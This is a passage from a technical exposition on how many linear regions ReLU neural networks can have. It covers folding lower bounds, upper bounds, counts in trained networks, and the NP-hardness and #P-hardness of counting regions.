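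All the groups together divide part of the input space into a grid of p^n₀ cubes and map every cube onto the same unit cube. Each further layer repeats this, except for the last hidden layer, whose n_L units instead cut the unit cube with hyperplanes in general position. Every cube in the original input space then contains a copy of that arrangement. This proves their Theorem 4: for a network with n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L, each at least n₀, the maximum number of linear regions is at least

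⌊n₁/n₀⌋^n₀ · ⌊n₂/n₀⌋^n₀ · … · ⌊n_{L−1}/n₀⌋^n₀ · [C(n_L, 0) + C(n_L, 1) + … + C(n_L, n₀)],

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

In the running example, each of the first two layers has 16 units for each of the two coordinates. The first layer folds a 16 by 16 grid of squares onto one square, and the second layer does the same to that square, so the input plane contains 256 · 256 = 65,536 small squares. The third layer draws 32 lines, which cut each small square into 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 pieces. The total is 65,536 · 529 = 34,668,544 regions, over 7,000 times as many as one layer of 96 units can have.

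When all layers have the same width n, the bound grows at least as fast as (n/n₀)^((L−1)n₀) · n^n₀, up to a constant. This is exponential in the number of layers but only polynomial in their width. As far as Stargalla and colleagues know, Pascanu and colleagues published the first bounds in terms of a network's architecture. Pascanu's lower bound has the exponent L − 1 where this one has (L − 1)n₀, and in the running example it guarantees only 16 · 16 · 529 = 135,424 regions.

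Comparing networks with equal numbers of units isn't quite fair, because connections between two wide hidden layers add many weights. With a single output, the three-layer network has 2,241 weights and biases, while one layer of 96 units has 385. A one-layer network with 2,241 weights and biases would have 560 units and at most 157,081 regions. The deep network can still have about 220 times as many regions.

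*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) improves the folding construction. In the original construction, every unit in the group is off where x is negative, so the layer's output is constant there and later layers cannot divide that piece further. With at least three units in a layer, the weights can be chosen so that later layers divide this piece too. For one input, this gives exactly (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_L + 1) regions, which the paper proves is the maximum. For several inputs, if every layer has at least 3n₀ units, it replaces ⌊n_i/n₀⌋ in Theorem 4 with ⌊n_i/n₀⌋ + 1. The guaranteed number of regions in the running example rises to 17² · 17² · 529 = 44,182,609.

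### Upper bounds

The simplest upper bound for a network with N units is 2^N, since each activation region has its own pattern of active and inactive units. This bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs, n₀. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues introduced an upper bound that does. For L layers of equal width n and a fixed n₀, it grows like n^(L·n₀). The lower bound in Theorem 4 grows at the same rate, so when n₀ and L are fixed, the two bounds differ by at most a constant factor.

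Guido Montúfar gave a more precise bound later that year. A layer's borders are flat within each activation region of the earlier layers, so the hyperplane formula limits the number of pieces they can cut that region into. Multiplying these limits over all the layers gives at most

∏ₗ [C(n_l, 0) + C(n_l, 1) + … + C(n_l, d_l)], with d_l = min(n₀, n₁, …, n_{l−1}).

The number d_l appears because the outputs of an affine map through a narrow layer cannot vary in more directions than the layer has units. In the running example, d_l is 2 for every layer and each factor is 529, so the cap is 529³ = 148,035,889.

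A narrow layer lowers the cap most when it is near the input. If the first layer of the running example had one unit instead of 32, every later border would be parallel to that unit's border, and the cap would fall to 2 · 33 · 33 = 2,178. If only the last layer had one unit, the cap would be 529 · 529 · 2 = 559,682. Serra and colleagues call this the bottleneck effect.

They also noticed that units that are off have the same effect as missing units: within a region, the outputs of a layer vary in no more directions than it has units on. Their upper bound is the sum of all products

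C(n₁, j₁) · C(n₂, j₂) · … · C(n_L, j_L)

in which each j_l is a whole number between 0 and min(n₀, n₁ − j₁, …, n_{l−1} − j_{l−1}, n_l). Here n_l − j_l stands for the number of units that are on in layer l. In the version of the example with a single first-layer unit, the network is constant wherever that unit is off, so half the plane is one region. The other half has at most 33 · 33 = 1,089 regions, and the cap falls from 2,178 to 1,090.

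For the original three layers of 32, the 2018 bound is still 529³. With only two inputs, the number of units that are on rarely matters, because two of them are already enough to preserve both directions. These are the bounds side by side:

| Network and result | Kind | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| one layer of 96, Zaslavsky 1975 | exact maximum | 4,657 |
| three layers of 32, Pascanu and colleagues | lower bound | 135,424 |
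| three layers of 32, Montúfar and colleagues 2014 | lower bound | 34,668,544 |
| three layers of 32, Serra and colleagues 2018 | lower bound | 44,182,609 |
| three layers of 32, Montúfar 2017 and Serra and colleagues 2018 | upper bound | 148,035,889 |
| any arrangement of 96 units | upper bound | 2⁹⁶ ≈ 8 × 10²⁸ |

The true maximum for three layers of 32 is therefore known to within a factor of about 3.4.

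*A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (Hinz and van de Geer, 2020) derives the bound 2^N, Montúfar's bound and the bound of Serra and colleagues from a single method. The method tracks how many regions have outputs that vary in zero directions, one, two and so on, and updates these counts layer by layer with a matrix. This makes it easier to see how the bounds behave in very deep networks. If the input and every layer have the same odd width n, the strongest of these bounds grows like 2^(L(n−1)) with the number of layers L, which is how 2^N would grow if each layer had one unit fewer.

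They also report that, in the limit of wide layers, Montúfar's 2017 upper bound exceeds the 2014 lower bound by a factor of at most e^(n₀(L−1)). This maximum is about 55 for two inputs and three layers, though the actual factor in the running example is only about 4. For 784 inputs and three layers, the maximum is about 10⁶⁸¹. Because this constant factor depends on the number of inputs, "same order of growth" means little for images.

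### When one layer can have more

Deep networks can have exponentially more regions than shallow ones, as many summaries say, but Serra and colleagues show that this depends on the number of inputs. If there are at least as many inputs as units, a single layer can have strictly more regions than two or more layers of equal width with the same total number of units. As the number of layers grows, and the number of inputs grows to match, the deep network's maximum approaches zero as a fraction of the shallow one's.

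This is because a single layer with enough inputs can realise every pattern, but a deep network never can. When every unit in the first layer is off, the second layer receives only zeros, so only one pattern is possible in the later layers. Partly inactive layers also rule out patterns, but fewer.

The number of regions a network of six units can have depends on how the units are arranged in layers. With two inputs, a single layer of six can have 22 regions. Serra and colleagues give an example of a network with three layers of two units that has 20, and their upper bound for this architecture is 30. With six inputs, the single layer can have all 64 possible regions, but the bound for the three-layer network is still 30, because the output of its two-unit first layer has at most two dimensions however many inputs there are.

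This matters for image networks, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs. Theorem 4 doesn't apply to a network with 784 inputs unless every layer has at least 784 units. At exactly that width, each ⌊n_i/n₀⌋ is 1, so the earlier layers don't raise the bound, and the theorem guarantees only the 2⁷⁸⁴ regions that the last layer could have alone. Folding starts to raise the bound only at 1,568 units per layer, two for each input. However, a deep network with many inputs can still have exponentially many regions. Serra and colleagues show that L layers of width n can have on the order of 2^(2Ln/3) regions when there are at least n/3 inputs.

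### Other activations and architectures

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. Its output still varies when a ReLU would be off, so the 2018 refinement does not apply. Goujon and colleagues point out that Montúfar's 2017 bound therefore suits leaky ReLUs better than ordinary ones. They also generalise it to activation functions with any number of pieces. If each unit applies a function with κ pieces, C(n_l, j) in the bound becomes C(n_l, j) · (κ − 1)^j. A network with L layers of width W ≥ n₀ then has at most (κW)^(L·n₀) regions. The number of pieces therefore plays much the same role as the width, while depth appears in the exponent.

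A maxout unit computes several affine functions and outputs the largest. Montúfar and colleagues show that the number of regions in a maxout network can also grow exponentially with depth. Serra and colleagues gave the first upper bound for several layers, by treating each border where two of a unit's affine functions are equal as a complete hyperplane. For three layers of 32 units, with two inputs and three affine functions per unit, their bound is 4,657³, or about 101 billion. But the three borders within a unit never meet as three unrelated lines would. Goujon and colleagues use this to lower the bound to 2,049³, or about 8.6 billion.

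Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. A convolutional layer is equivalent to an ordinary layer with many weights set to zero and the rest shared across positions, so every upper bound for ordinary networks still holds. The lower bounds need new constructions, because the folding weights above may not be shared in this way. Xiong and colleagues provide some in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), along with the exact maximum for one layer. According to Goujon and colleagues, these results show that convolutional networks produce more regions per parameter than ordinary ones.

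Recent work has mostly extended these results to other settings. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) treats ternary networks, whose weights take only three values, and gives explicit formulas for the folding construction. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) also writes out the folding map, but uses it to build networks with complicated topology instead of many regions.

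Su and Liu (2026), in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions*, study Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which put a learned one-variable function on each connection and add the results at each unit. If each function has at most k pieces and no hidden layer is narrower than the input, the maximum number of regions grows like k^(n₀T) for n₀ inputs and T layers. For two inputs, one hidden layer of two units, one output and k = 10, they show the maximum is between 10,000 and 36,100, where the previous upper bound was 1,000,000.

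In the same paper, Su and Liu also study ordinary ReLU networks, fixing the total number of weights and biases, Λ, instead of the number of units, and letting the widths vary. The maximum number of regions then grows like Λ^(n₀⌈T/2⌉) for T hidden layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With two inputs, this is Λ² for one or two hidden layers and Λ⁴ for three. Two neighbouring layers cannot both be wide, because the number of connections between them is the product of their widths. When Λ is large, the best design roughly alternates wide and narrow layers, so only every other layer adds to the exponent. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network can keep its widths fixed and use the additional parameters for extra kinks in every layer, which gives Λ^(n₀T).

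### What a maximum means for a trained network

The upper bounds hold for all weights, including trained ones. Hinz and van de Geer prove Montúfar's 2017 bound for the number of activation patterns that occur, with zero counted as off, so it also covers the thin regions. At most 148,035,889 of the running example's 2⁹⁶ syntactic paths are therefore feasible. Upper bounds can also rule out an architecture for a particular task. For instance, a single layer of 96 ReLUs cannot exactly compute a function of two inputs that has 5,000 linear regions, although it might approximate one well.

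This guarantee quickly becomes useless as the number of inputs grows. With 784 inputs and the same three layers of 32 units, Montúfar's 2017 bound would be 2⁹⁶, the same as the trivial bound, and the 2018 bound would be lower than that by less than a factor of six.

The lower bounds are much less informative about a trained network. They guarantee only that some setting of the weights gives many regions. If all the weights are zero, the same network has a constant output and therefore only one region. Hanin and Rolnick make this point in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), where they also prove that networks with random initial weights have, on average, far fewer regions than the exponential maximum. Goujon and colleagues warn that the weights needed to reach the lower bound may be very specific and hard to find in practice.

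The weights do not have to be exact, though. Montúfar and colleagues observe that a linear region has positive volume, so a small enough change to the weights cannot make it disappear. Any setting with 34,668,544 regions therefore lies in a small ball of settings with at least as many. Random weights have a positive probability of landing in that ball, though Montúfar and colleagues note that this probability may be very small.

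The function can also vary less freely than a large region count suggests. The 34,668,544 regions in the folding construction are 65,536 copies, some mirrored, of one 529-piece pattern, and 2,241 numbers determine them all. Changing the formula on one region would change the formulas on many others. Montúfar and colleagues suggest this rigidity might help deep networks generalise to new examples, but they do not test this.

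## How many regions do real networks have?

Before training, the running example has about 4,600 activation regions, although some settings of its weights give it more than 34 million. In two papers from 2019, Hanin and Rolnick explained why random weights produce so few regions and tested whether training adds many more. They counted regions on lines and planes, whereas in a space with 784 inputs, a single layer of 32 units makes over four billion.

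### Counting along a line

As an input moves along a straight line through the input space, the activation pattern changes only where some unit's preactivation crosses zero. The number of regions on the line is therefore at most one more than the total number of crossings across all units.

To estimate the crossings of one unit, write its preactivation as s(x) + b, where s(x) is the weighted sum of its incoming numbers at position x on the line and b is its bias. The preactivation crosses zero where the graph of s meets the horizontal line at height −b. Over a very short stretch of length dx, s changes by about |s′(x)|·dx. The probability that a random bias puts a crossing there is |s′(x)|·dx times the probability density of b at −s(x). If the average slope is at most C_grad and the density is at most C_bias, a stretch of length ℓ contains on average at most ℓ·C_grad·C_bias crossings for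 each unit. With N units, the average number of regions on the stretch is at most

1 + N·ℓ·C_grad·C_bias.

Depth affects this bound only through the slopes. A unit can cross zero many times only if s swings up and down over a wide range, which takes steep slopes, or if the bias falls inside a narrow range where s swings. The sawtooth from the previous section has both steep slopes and well-placed biases. Its slope is 2 or −2 after one layer and doubles in size with each further layer, and each layer has a bias that puts a border exactly halfway up every tooth. Random weights of the usual size keep the slopes roughly constant from layer to layer. The sawtooth is also fragile. In an experiment in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, the earlier of the two 2019 papers, a sawtooth network had far fewer pieces after random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added to its weights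 and biases.

Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, turned the upper bound into a formula for the average itself. It applies to wide networks whose weights and biases are independent Gaussian random numbers. If the preactivations in layer l have variance A_l + B_l·t² at position t, each unit in that layer contributes kinks to the output at an average density of

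√(A_l·B_l) / (π·(A_l + B_l·t²)).

With the variances of all weights and biases set to 1 (before the usual scaling by layer width), the formula gives 1/2, 1/3 and about 0.23 kinks per unit in the first three layers for inputs between −1 and 1. For three layers of 64 units, it predicts 69.06 linear regions in that interval, and simulated networks averaged 68.72.

The theorem covers only bounded stretches of a line. But as the stretch grows to cover the whole line, the integral of the density approaches 1 for every layer, so each unit contributes one kink on average, regardless of its depth. A unit in a one-layer network contributes exactly one, because a line crosses its flat border once. A deep random network therefore has about as many regions along a line as a shallow one with the same number of units.

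Counting activation regions instead of linear regions would make almost no difference. The two counts differ only where every unit in some later layer is off, and Özkan and Hirsch show that this has probability 2⁻ⁿ for a layer of n units with random weights.

### From lines to spaces

The main theorem of the second 2019 paper, Theorem 5, extends the upper bound to any number of inputs n₀. It applies to a network with N units, one output, no shared weights, and random weights and biases that meet four conditions:

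1. The weights have a joint probability density, which gives exact coincidences probability 0.
2. Any group of biases has a density too, even when all the weights and the other biases are known.
3. The gradients stay moderate: for every unit z, every input x and every m ≥ 1, the average of ‖∇z(x)‖^m is at most C_grad^m.
4. The biases stay spread out: given all the other weights and biases, the density of any k biases is at most C_bias^k.

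Under these conditions there are constants T and δ₀, which depend only on C_grad and C_bias, such that for every cube with sides longer than δ₀, the average number of activation regions in the cube, divided by its volume, is at most

(T·N)^n₀ / n₀! if N ≥ n₀, and 2^N if N ≤ n₀.

The exponent comes from the result for lines. If a line meets at most about N regions per unit of length, a square should contain at most about N² per unit of area, a cube about N³ per unit of volume, and so on. Hanin and Rolnick expect the average number of regions in the whole space to be at most about N^n₀/n₀!, which is also roughly the number for a single layer of N units. They support this with a heuristic argument and experiments, but the theorem doesn't prove it, because the theorem bounds a density and leaves T unspecified.

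The running example has N = 96 and n₀ = 2, so the estimate is 96²/2 = 4,608, close to the maximum of 4,657 for a single layer of 96 units. That means each pair of borders crosses about once. To reach 34 million regions, the average pair would have to cross thousands of times.

The theorem holds for any distribution of weights that meets its conditions, including the distribution of trained weights produced by repeating a training procedure from different random starts. The conditions are easy to check at the start of training, because the biases are independent of everything else and, for the usual random weights, C_grad has a bound that depends only on the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers. That sum is 3/32 in the running example.

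Training can undermine the last two conditions. It can make gradients steeper where the data require sudden changes in the output. It also adjusts the biases and weights together, so the weights may nearly determine a bias, making its density given the weights very high. The folding constructions use both steep gradients and precisely placed biases. Hanin and Rolnick acknowledged that there is "no a priori reason" for the two constants to stay bounded during training. They thought C_grad probably stays bounded in extremely wide networks, whose weights barely move, but had not checked all the details. For other networks, they relied on experiments.

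### The 2019 experiments

The counts are exact. The program takes the units one at a time, from the first layer to the last, and keeps a list of the regions found so far, with the affine function on each. If a new unit's preactivation is positive at some corners of a region and negative at others, the program cuts that region in two. The method also works in three or more dimensions, but the list soon becomes too long.

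The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* reports the number of regions along lines through the origin and a random training image, with 100 lines in each of six training runs. Before training, the number of regions on a line was very close to the number of units. It fell slightly early in training, then rose again, and stayed within a small factor of its initial value over 20 epochs (passes through the training data). All the networks classified between 95% and 98% of the test images correctly.

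For the second paper, Hanin and Rolnick counted regions in planes through the origin and two random training images, using five planes in each of ten runs. The counts started near N²/2, which is 1,800 for a network with three layers of 20 units, and also dipped and recovered over 20 epochs.

But a network may not need many regions to recognise digits, so Hanin and Rolnick next tried tasks where more regions should help. They replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which a network can only memorise. One network had three hidden layers of 32 units, like the running example, but 784 inputs. They expected about 96 regions along a line, one per hidden unit, and averaged their counts over 100 lines and 40 runs. Networks that had to memorise more labels ended with slightly more regions, and no count changed by more than a small constant factor.

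The other task, for which they built the running example, was memorising random yes-or-no labels for random points in the plane. The network started with about 4,608 regions, and the count rose over 2,000 epochs. It rose more when there were more points to memorise, until there were so many points that the network essentially failed to learn. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights did not raise the count beyond a small multiple of its starting value. The folding construction from 2014 gives the same architecture 34,668,544 regions, about 7,500 times the starting count.

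### Newer counts for the same network

*Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-points experiment with the same architecture, training for up to 50,000 epochs. It counted only the regions that meet the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so its starting counts are lower. Each number is an average over five runs.

| Points to memorise | Start | After 10,000 epochs | After 50,000 epochs |
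|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 68 | 41 |

No count at any stage was more than four times the starting value, even after 25 times as many epochs as in 2019. But "a small constant factor" no longer describes the decreases, since the count fell by a factor of 28 with 10,000 points.

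With 10,000 points, the number of regions collapsed and the network failed to learn a useful boundary between the two labels. The size of the collapse also depends on the optimiser. With 5,000 points, 962 regions remained after 10,000 epochs of plain stochastic gradient descent, compared with 452 for Adam. Qi and colleagues count this as a collapse too, although 962 is only 16% below the starting value. For every number of points, the starting counts of the five runs have a standard deviation of at most three regions, which is surprisingly small for independently drawn weights. If the runs shared a starting point, the results would vary more across random starts than the reported spread suggests.

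In a separate experiment, they trained networks with one input and three equal layers to match functions with a known number of linear pieces. According to the upper bound, three layers with a total of 5 units could have enough regions for 16 pieces, but the smallest network that learned such a function accurately in at least two of three runs had 144 units. For functions with 24 or 32 pieces, no network succeeded, even with 192 units, the largest size tested.

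So in these small networks, training produces far fewer regions than the architecture allows. This may be a result of the usual training methods rather than a general limit. Qi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Milkert, Hyde and Laine on forcing ReLU networks to have exponentially many regions, both at the start of training and during it.

### What "surprisingly few" does not mean

The title of the second 2019 paper calls activation patterns "surprisingly few", meaning few compared with the maximum for a deep network. The bound N^n₀/n₀! doesn't grow exponentially with depth, but its exponent n₀ is the number of inputs, and most networks have far more than two inputs.

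When a network has fewer units than inputs, Theorem 5 gives only the bound 2^N, which holds for every network with N units. This is the case for an MNIST network with 96 units, since MNIST has 784 inputs. For networks with more than 784 units, the theorem's formula, N^784/784!, is smaller than 2^N only from about 2,400 units upward.

And these networks really do have enormous numbers of regions. Consider just the first 32 units of the MNIST network. With random weights, their borders are 32 hyperplanes in general position in a space of 784 dimensions, so they make

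2³² = 4,294,967,296

regions, one for every pattern of 32 units. The later layers can only divide these further, so the whole network has at least that many activation regions.

Training is unlikely to change this number. All 2³² patterns occur if no unit's list of 784 weights is a weighted sum of the other units' lists, because we can then find an input that produces any 32 preactivations we choose. Some of those inputs will have brightness values that no real image has, but the function is still defined for them. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so more than 99.99% of these regions contain none of them.

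The counts on lines and planes barely reflect the total number of regions. A line crosses each of the 32 hyperplanes at most once, so it passes through at most 33 of the four billion regions. A plane meets at most 529, about one in eight million. A count that stays near 96 on a line, or near 4,608 on a plane, is useful for comparing networks or stages of training, but it does not mean that anyone could list all the regions.

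For a larger example, take one hidden layer of a million units and 784 inputs. The number of regions is C(10⁶, 0) + C(10⁶, 1) + … + C(10⁶, 784). The last term is more than a thousand times as large as the one before it, so it is practically the whole sum, and it is close to (10⁶)⁷⁸⁴/784!:

- (10⁶)⁷⁸⁴ = 10⁴⁷⁰⁴
- 784! ≈ 10^1930.5
- 10⁴⁷⁰⁴ / 10^1930.5 = 10^2773.5

The exact value is slightly smaller, about 10^2773.4 regions. Doubling the number of units would multiply this by about 2^784, or 10^236. The estimate N^n₀/n₀! also gives roughly 10^2773 regions for a deep network with a million units and random weights.

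In program terms, a million if-statements allow 2^1,000,000 syntactic paths, or about 10^301,030. Nearly all of them are infeasible, which is what the 2019 results are about, but anyone who wants to examine every feasible path still has 10^2,773 to examine.

### Where regions gather during training

An average can stay nearly constant even when local values change a lot, so later studies have looked at how densely the borders are packed in particular places, especially near the training data.

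Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, followed networks for much longer than 20 epochs. "Grokking" means that a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data. To estimate how many borders pass near a data point, they surround the point with a small frame of probe points, send the probes through the network, and count, layer by layer, the units that are on for some probes and off for others. The method is approximate, because it treats each layer's input as the convex hull of the transformed probes, and it counts nearby borders instead of regions. But it works in high-dimensional spaces where listing regions is hopeless.

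Near the data, the number of borders fell, rose, and then fell again during training. In a four-layer network with 200 units per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the final drop began after about 10,000 training steps. Exact drawings of planes through three training images showed the borders moving away from the images and gathering around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. At about the same time, the network began to resist adversarial examples.

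This may explain why the 2019 counts looked so stable. Twenty epochs on MNIST's 60,000 training images, at the second paper's batch size of 128, are about 9,400 steps. Hanin and Rolnick saw a dip and a recovery, which would match the first fall and the rise, and they may have stopped shortly before the second fall. The match is only suggestive, because the networks and the amounts of data were different, and Hanin and Rolnick counted regions along whole lines and planes instead of near data points.

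Humayun and colleagues saw similar behaviour in convolutional networks, in the 18-layer image network ResNet18, and in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. But "always" in their title is too strong, because they report that grokking did not occur with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each layer's values during training. They removed batch normalisation from the ResNet18 they trained on the image collection CIFAR10. They also conclude that the migration of regions causes grokking, but most of their evidence is that the two happen together.

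Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, put the density near the data on a firmer mathematical footing. They add a little Gaussian noise to every bias of a network, take the average amount of border per unit of volume around a point, and average that over the data. They call the result the network's local complexity. To a good approximation, it is a sum over all units of

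‖∇z(x)‖ × (density of the noisy bias where the preactivation is zero),

averaged over the noise and the data, and counting a unit only at inputs where it can affect the output. This is the crossing argument for lines again, now for one particular trained network. The added noise also takes care of the condition on biases that training might break in Theorem 5, because it keeps every bias spread out by a fixed amount. If the noise level stays the same, a large rise in local complexity requires steeper gradients near the data.

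They prove that local complexity is low when each layer's output varies in only a few directions near the data. They also prove that low local complexity limits the average gradient of the whole network near the data, and a smaller gradient makes it harder for gradient-based methods to find adversarial examples. In their own run on 1,000 MNIST images, local complexity and the average gradient both dropped late in training while robustness rose. Networks trained with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, typically had lower local complexity.

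These results don't provide a theory of how regions move. The inequality also depends on how strongly the later layers can amplify a change, and training alters that too, so the two quantities don't have to fall together. Patel and Montúfar found settings where the relationship was more complicated, and they describe the training dynamics as an open problem. They show that in shallow networks, local complexity changes little early in training, while the weights stay close to their starting values.

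Özkan and Hirsch measured the shift between classes directly. They trained networks to tell malignant from benign breast tumours using 30 measurements per sample, and counted how often a unit changed state along straight segments between held-out samples. Before training, their formula predicted an average of 70.98 changes between a malignant and a benign sample for the network with two layers of 64 units, and they measured 70.60. After 300 epochs, the counts had changed as follows.

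| Segment | Two layers of 64 | Three layers of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| between two malignant samples | −24.1% | −27.3% |
| between two benign samples | −22.5% | −25.9% |
| between a malignant and a benign sample | +18.6% | +15.5% |
| between random points unrelated to the data | −4.3% | −9.2% |

For the segments between samples, the change had the same direction in all 50 combinations of data split and random start. The effect was larger in later layers. In the three-layer network, the count between malignant samples fell by 7.7% in the first layer and by 48.5% in the third. This is strong evidence that training moved borders from within the classes to the space between them, but it comes from a single dataset of 569 samples.

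Smaller studies of networks with two inputs suggest that the pattern of regions depends on what the network has to learn. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) draws every region of small trained networks. For two of the target functions, the regions of a five-layer network followed the patterns in the training data. When a target was too difficult for the network, clusters of tiny regions formed near the centre. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) compares four training objectives on a simple two-dimensional dataset. A network trained as an ordinary classifier had the most regions, and one trained by self-distillation, which learns from its own outputs instead of from labels, had the largest regions on average. These counts come from a grid of sample points, so they can miss regions that lie between the points.

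### Larger networks

The 2019 result about random weights is proved for networks of any size whose layers are wide enough for their depth, and the 2026 formula agrees with it. However, the theorem does not cover networks with shared weights, such as convolutional networks. Hanin and Rolnick believed that similar results hold for convolutional networks but had not verified the details.

Their finding that training changes the counts little is less well supported. They observed it in small fully connected networks, mostly on MNIST, and left more complex tasks for later work. The exact counts since then come from networks of similar size. For ResNet18, Humayun and colleagues measured only the borders near individual points. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten categories, the number of borders near these points became very high in the middle of training. This seems at odds with the finding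 but doesn't refute it, because the number of borders on a whole plane through the input space could still have changed little while they gathered around the data.

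## Can the regions be counted or listed?

Hanin and Rolnick could count regions exactly because they looked only at lines and planes, where a small network has at most a few thousand. Over a whole input space, the list of regions may be too long to write down, and there may be no quick way to compute even their number. The first problem can occur without the second. Nobody could list the 10^2,773 regions of a single layer of a million units with 784 inputs, but a formula gives their number in a few lines of arithmetic.

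Stargalla and colleagues study the second obstacle using standard terms from complexity theory. A method is fast if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, here the number of digits needed to write the network's weights and biases. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for all problems whose solutions are quick to check, and NP-complete if its own solutions are also quick to check. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard or #P-hard problem has a fast method. An algorithm runs in polynomial space if the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, though its running time may be exponential.

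### One hidden layer

The simplest question is whether a network has more than one region. With one hidden layer, this is easy to decide under all six definitions. If any unit has a nonzero incoming weight, that unit's border splits the input space into two activation regions. Checking for multiple linear regions takes slightly more work, because the kinks of different units can cancel.

One can check for cancellation by grouping the units that share a border hyperplane. Within a group, every preactivation is a multiple c·g(x) of one affine function g, and the output layer gives each unit a weight a. Where g is positive, the units with positive c are on, and together they add g(x) times the sum of their products a·c to the output. Where g is negative, the units with negative c are on, and the sum runs over them instead. If the two sums are equal, the group adds the same affine function on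 both sides of the hyperplane and creates no kink. The network has a single linear region exactly when this happens in every group. In the identity x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x), the first unit has a = c = 1 and the second has a = c = −1, so both sums are 1.

Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard, again under all six definitions. Zaslavsky's formula gives the exact count for one hidden layer only when the hyperplanes are in general position, and in the networks for which counting is hard, they are not. These networks are built from graphs, which are sets of points with edges between some of them. Each network has one input per point and one unit per edge. A unit's preactivation is the difference between the inputs at the two ends of its edge. There are no biases, and the output is the sum of all the units.

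For a triangle, the preactivations are x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₁ − x₃. The three planes where they equal zero all contain the line x₁ = x₂ = x₃, so they cut the space into 6 regions, one for each order of the inputs by size. Three planes in general position would make 8. The two missing sign patterns would require x₁ > x₂ > x₃ > x₁ or the reverse, which is impossible. For larger graphs, counting the regions means counting the ways to direct every edge without creating a cycle, which is a #P-complete problem. Linial used this to prove that counting the regions of hyperplane arrangements is #P-complete, and Stargalla and colleagues extended the result to networks.

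Trained networks with one hidden layer rarely have such coincidences. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* counted the regions of trained networks with 4 inputs and one layer of 16 units, and every network had 2,517, the number the formula gives.

### A logic puzzle inside a network

Deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-complete even for networks with two hidden layers. Wang had proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard, but only for networks whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

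The proof of Stargalla and colleagues starts from SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to some variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses. Each clause is a list of variables, some with a "not" in front, and at least one entry in every clause must be true. For example, the formula

(not x₁) and (x₁ or x₂)

has one solution, with x₁ false and x₂ true. Writing 0 for false and 1 for true, this is the point (0, 1).

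The network takes x₁ and x₂ as ordinary real-valued inputs. For each clause, it computes a penalty: 1 minus the sum of the clause's entries, or 0 if that is negative, where "not x" counts as 1 − x. The penalties here are max(0, x₁) and max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). When all inputs are 0 or 1, a clause's penalty is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The network also adds up how far each input is from the nearer of 0 and 1. Call this sum D(x). With n variables and ε = 1/(n + 1), the output is

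f(x) = max(0, ε − D(x) − sum of the penalties).

In the example, ε is 1/3.

| Input | D | Penalties | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | about 0.13 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 1 | ½ | 0 |

The output is positive only near the solution, and the same holds for every formula. If some input is at least ε away from both 0 and 1, then D is at least ε and the output is 0. The output can therefore be positive only in small boxes around the points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. If such a point makes a clause false, all of the clause's entries are 0 there and at most ε anywhere in the box. A clause has at most n entries, so its penalty is at least 1 − nε = ε throughout the box, and the output is 0 there too.

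If the SAT formula has no solution, the network outputs 0 everywhere and has one linear region. Otherwise, it has at least two. A fast algorithm for deciding whether a network has more than one linear region would therefore solve SAT quickly. The problem is also in NP, because two activation patterns with full-dimensional regions and different affine functions prove that a network has more than one linear region, and both properties are quick to check.

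The term D(x) prevents false solutions between the corners. For example, no assignment satisfies all four of the clauses (x₁ or x₂), (x₁ or not x₂), (not x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂). But at (½, ½) every penalty is 0, so without D(x) the output would be positive there.

These networks are simple. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, the network has 800 units in the first layer and one in the second, and every weight is 0, ±1 or ±2. The only hard part is determining whether the second-layer unit ever turns on. The first layer creates many activation regions whether or not it does, which is why the question is easy for activation regions but hard for linear regions.

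The same proof, with a few more units, shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network has more than K linear regions, for any fixed K and any fixed number of hidden layers that is at least two.

### Equal networks and rough counts

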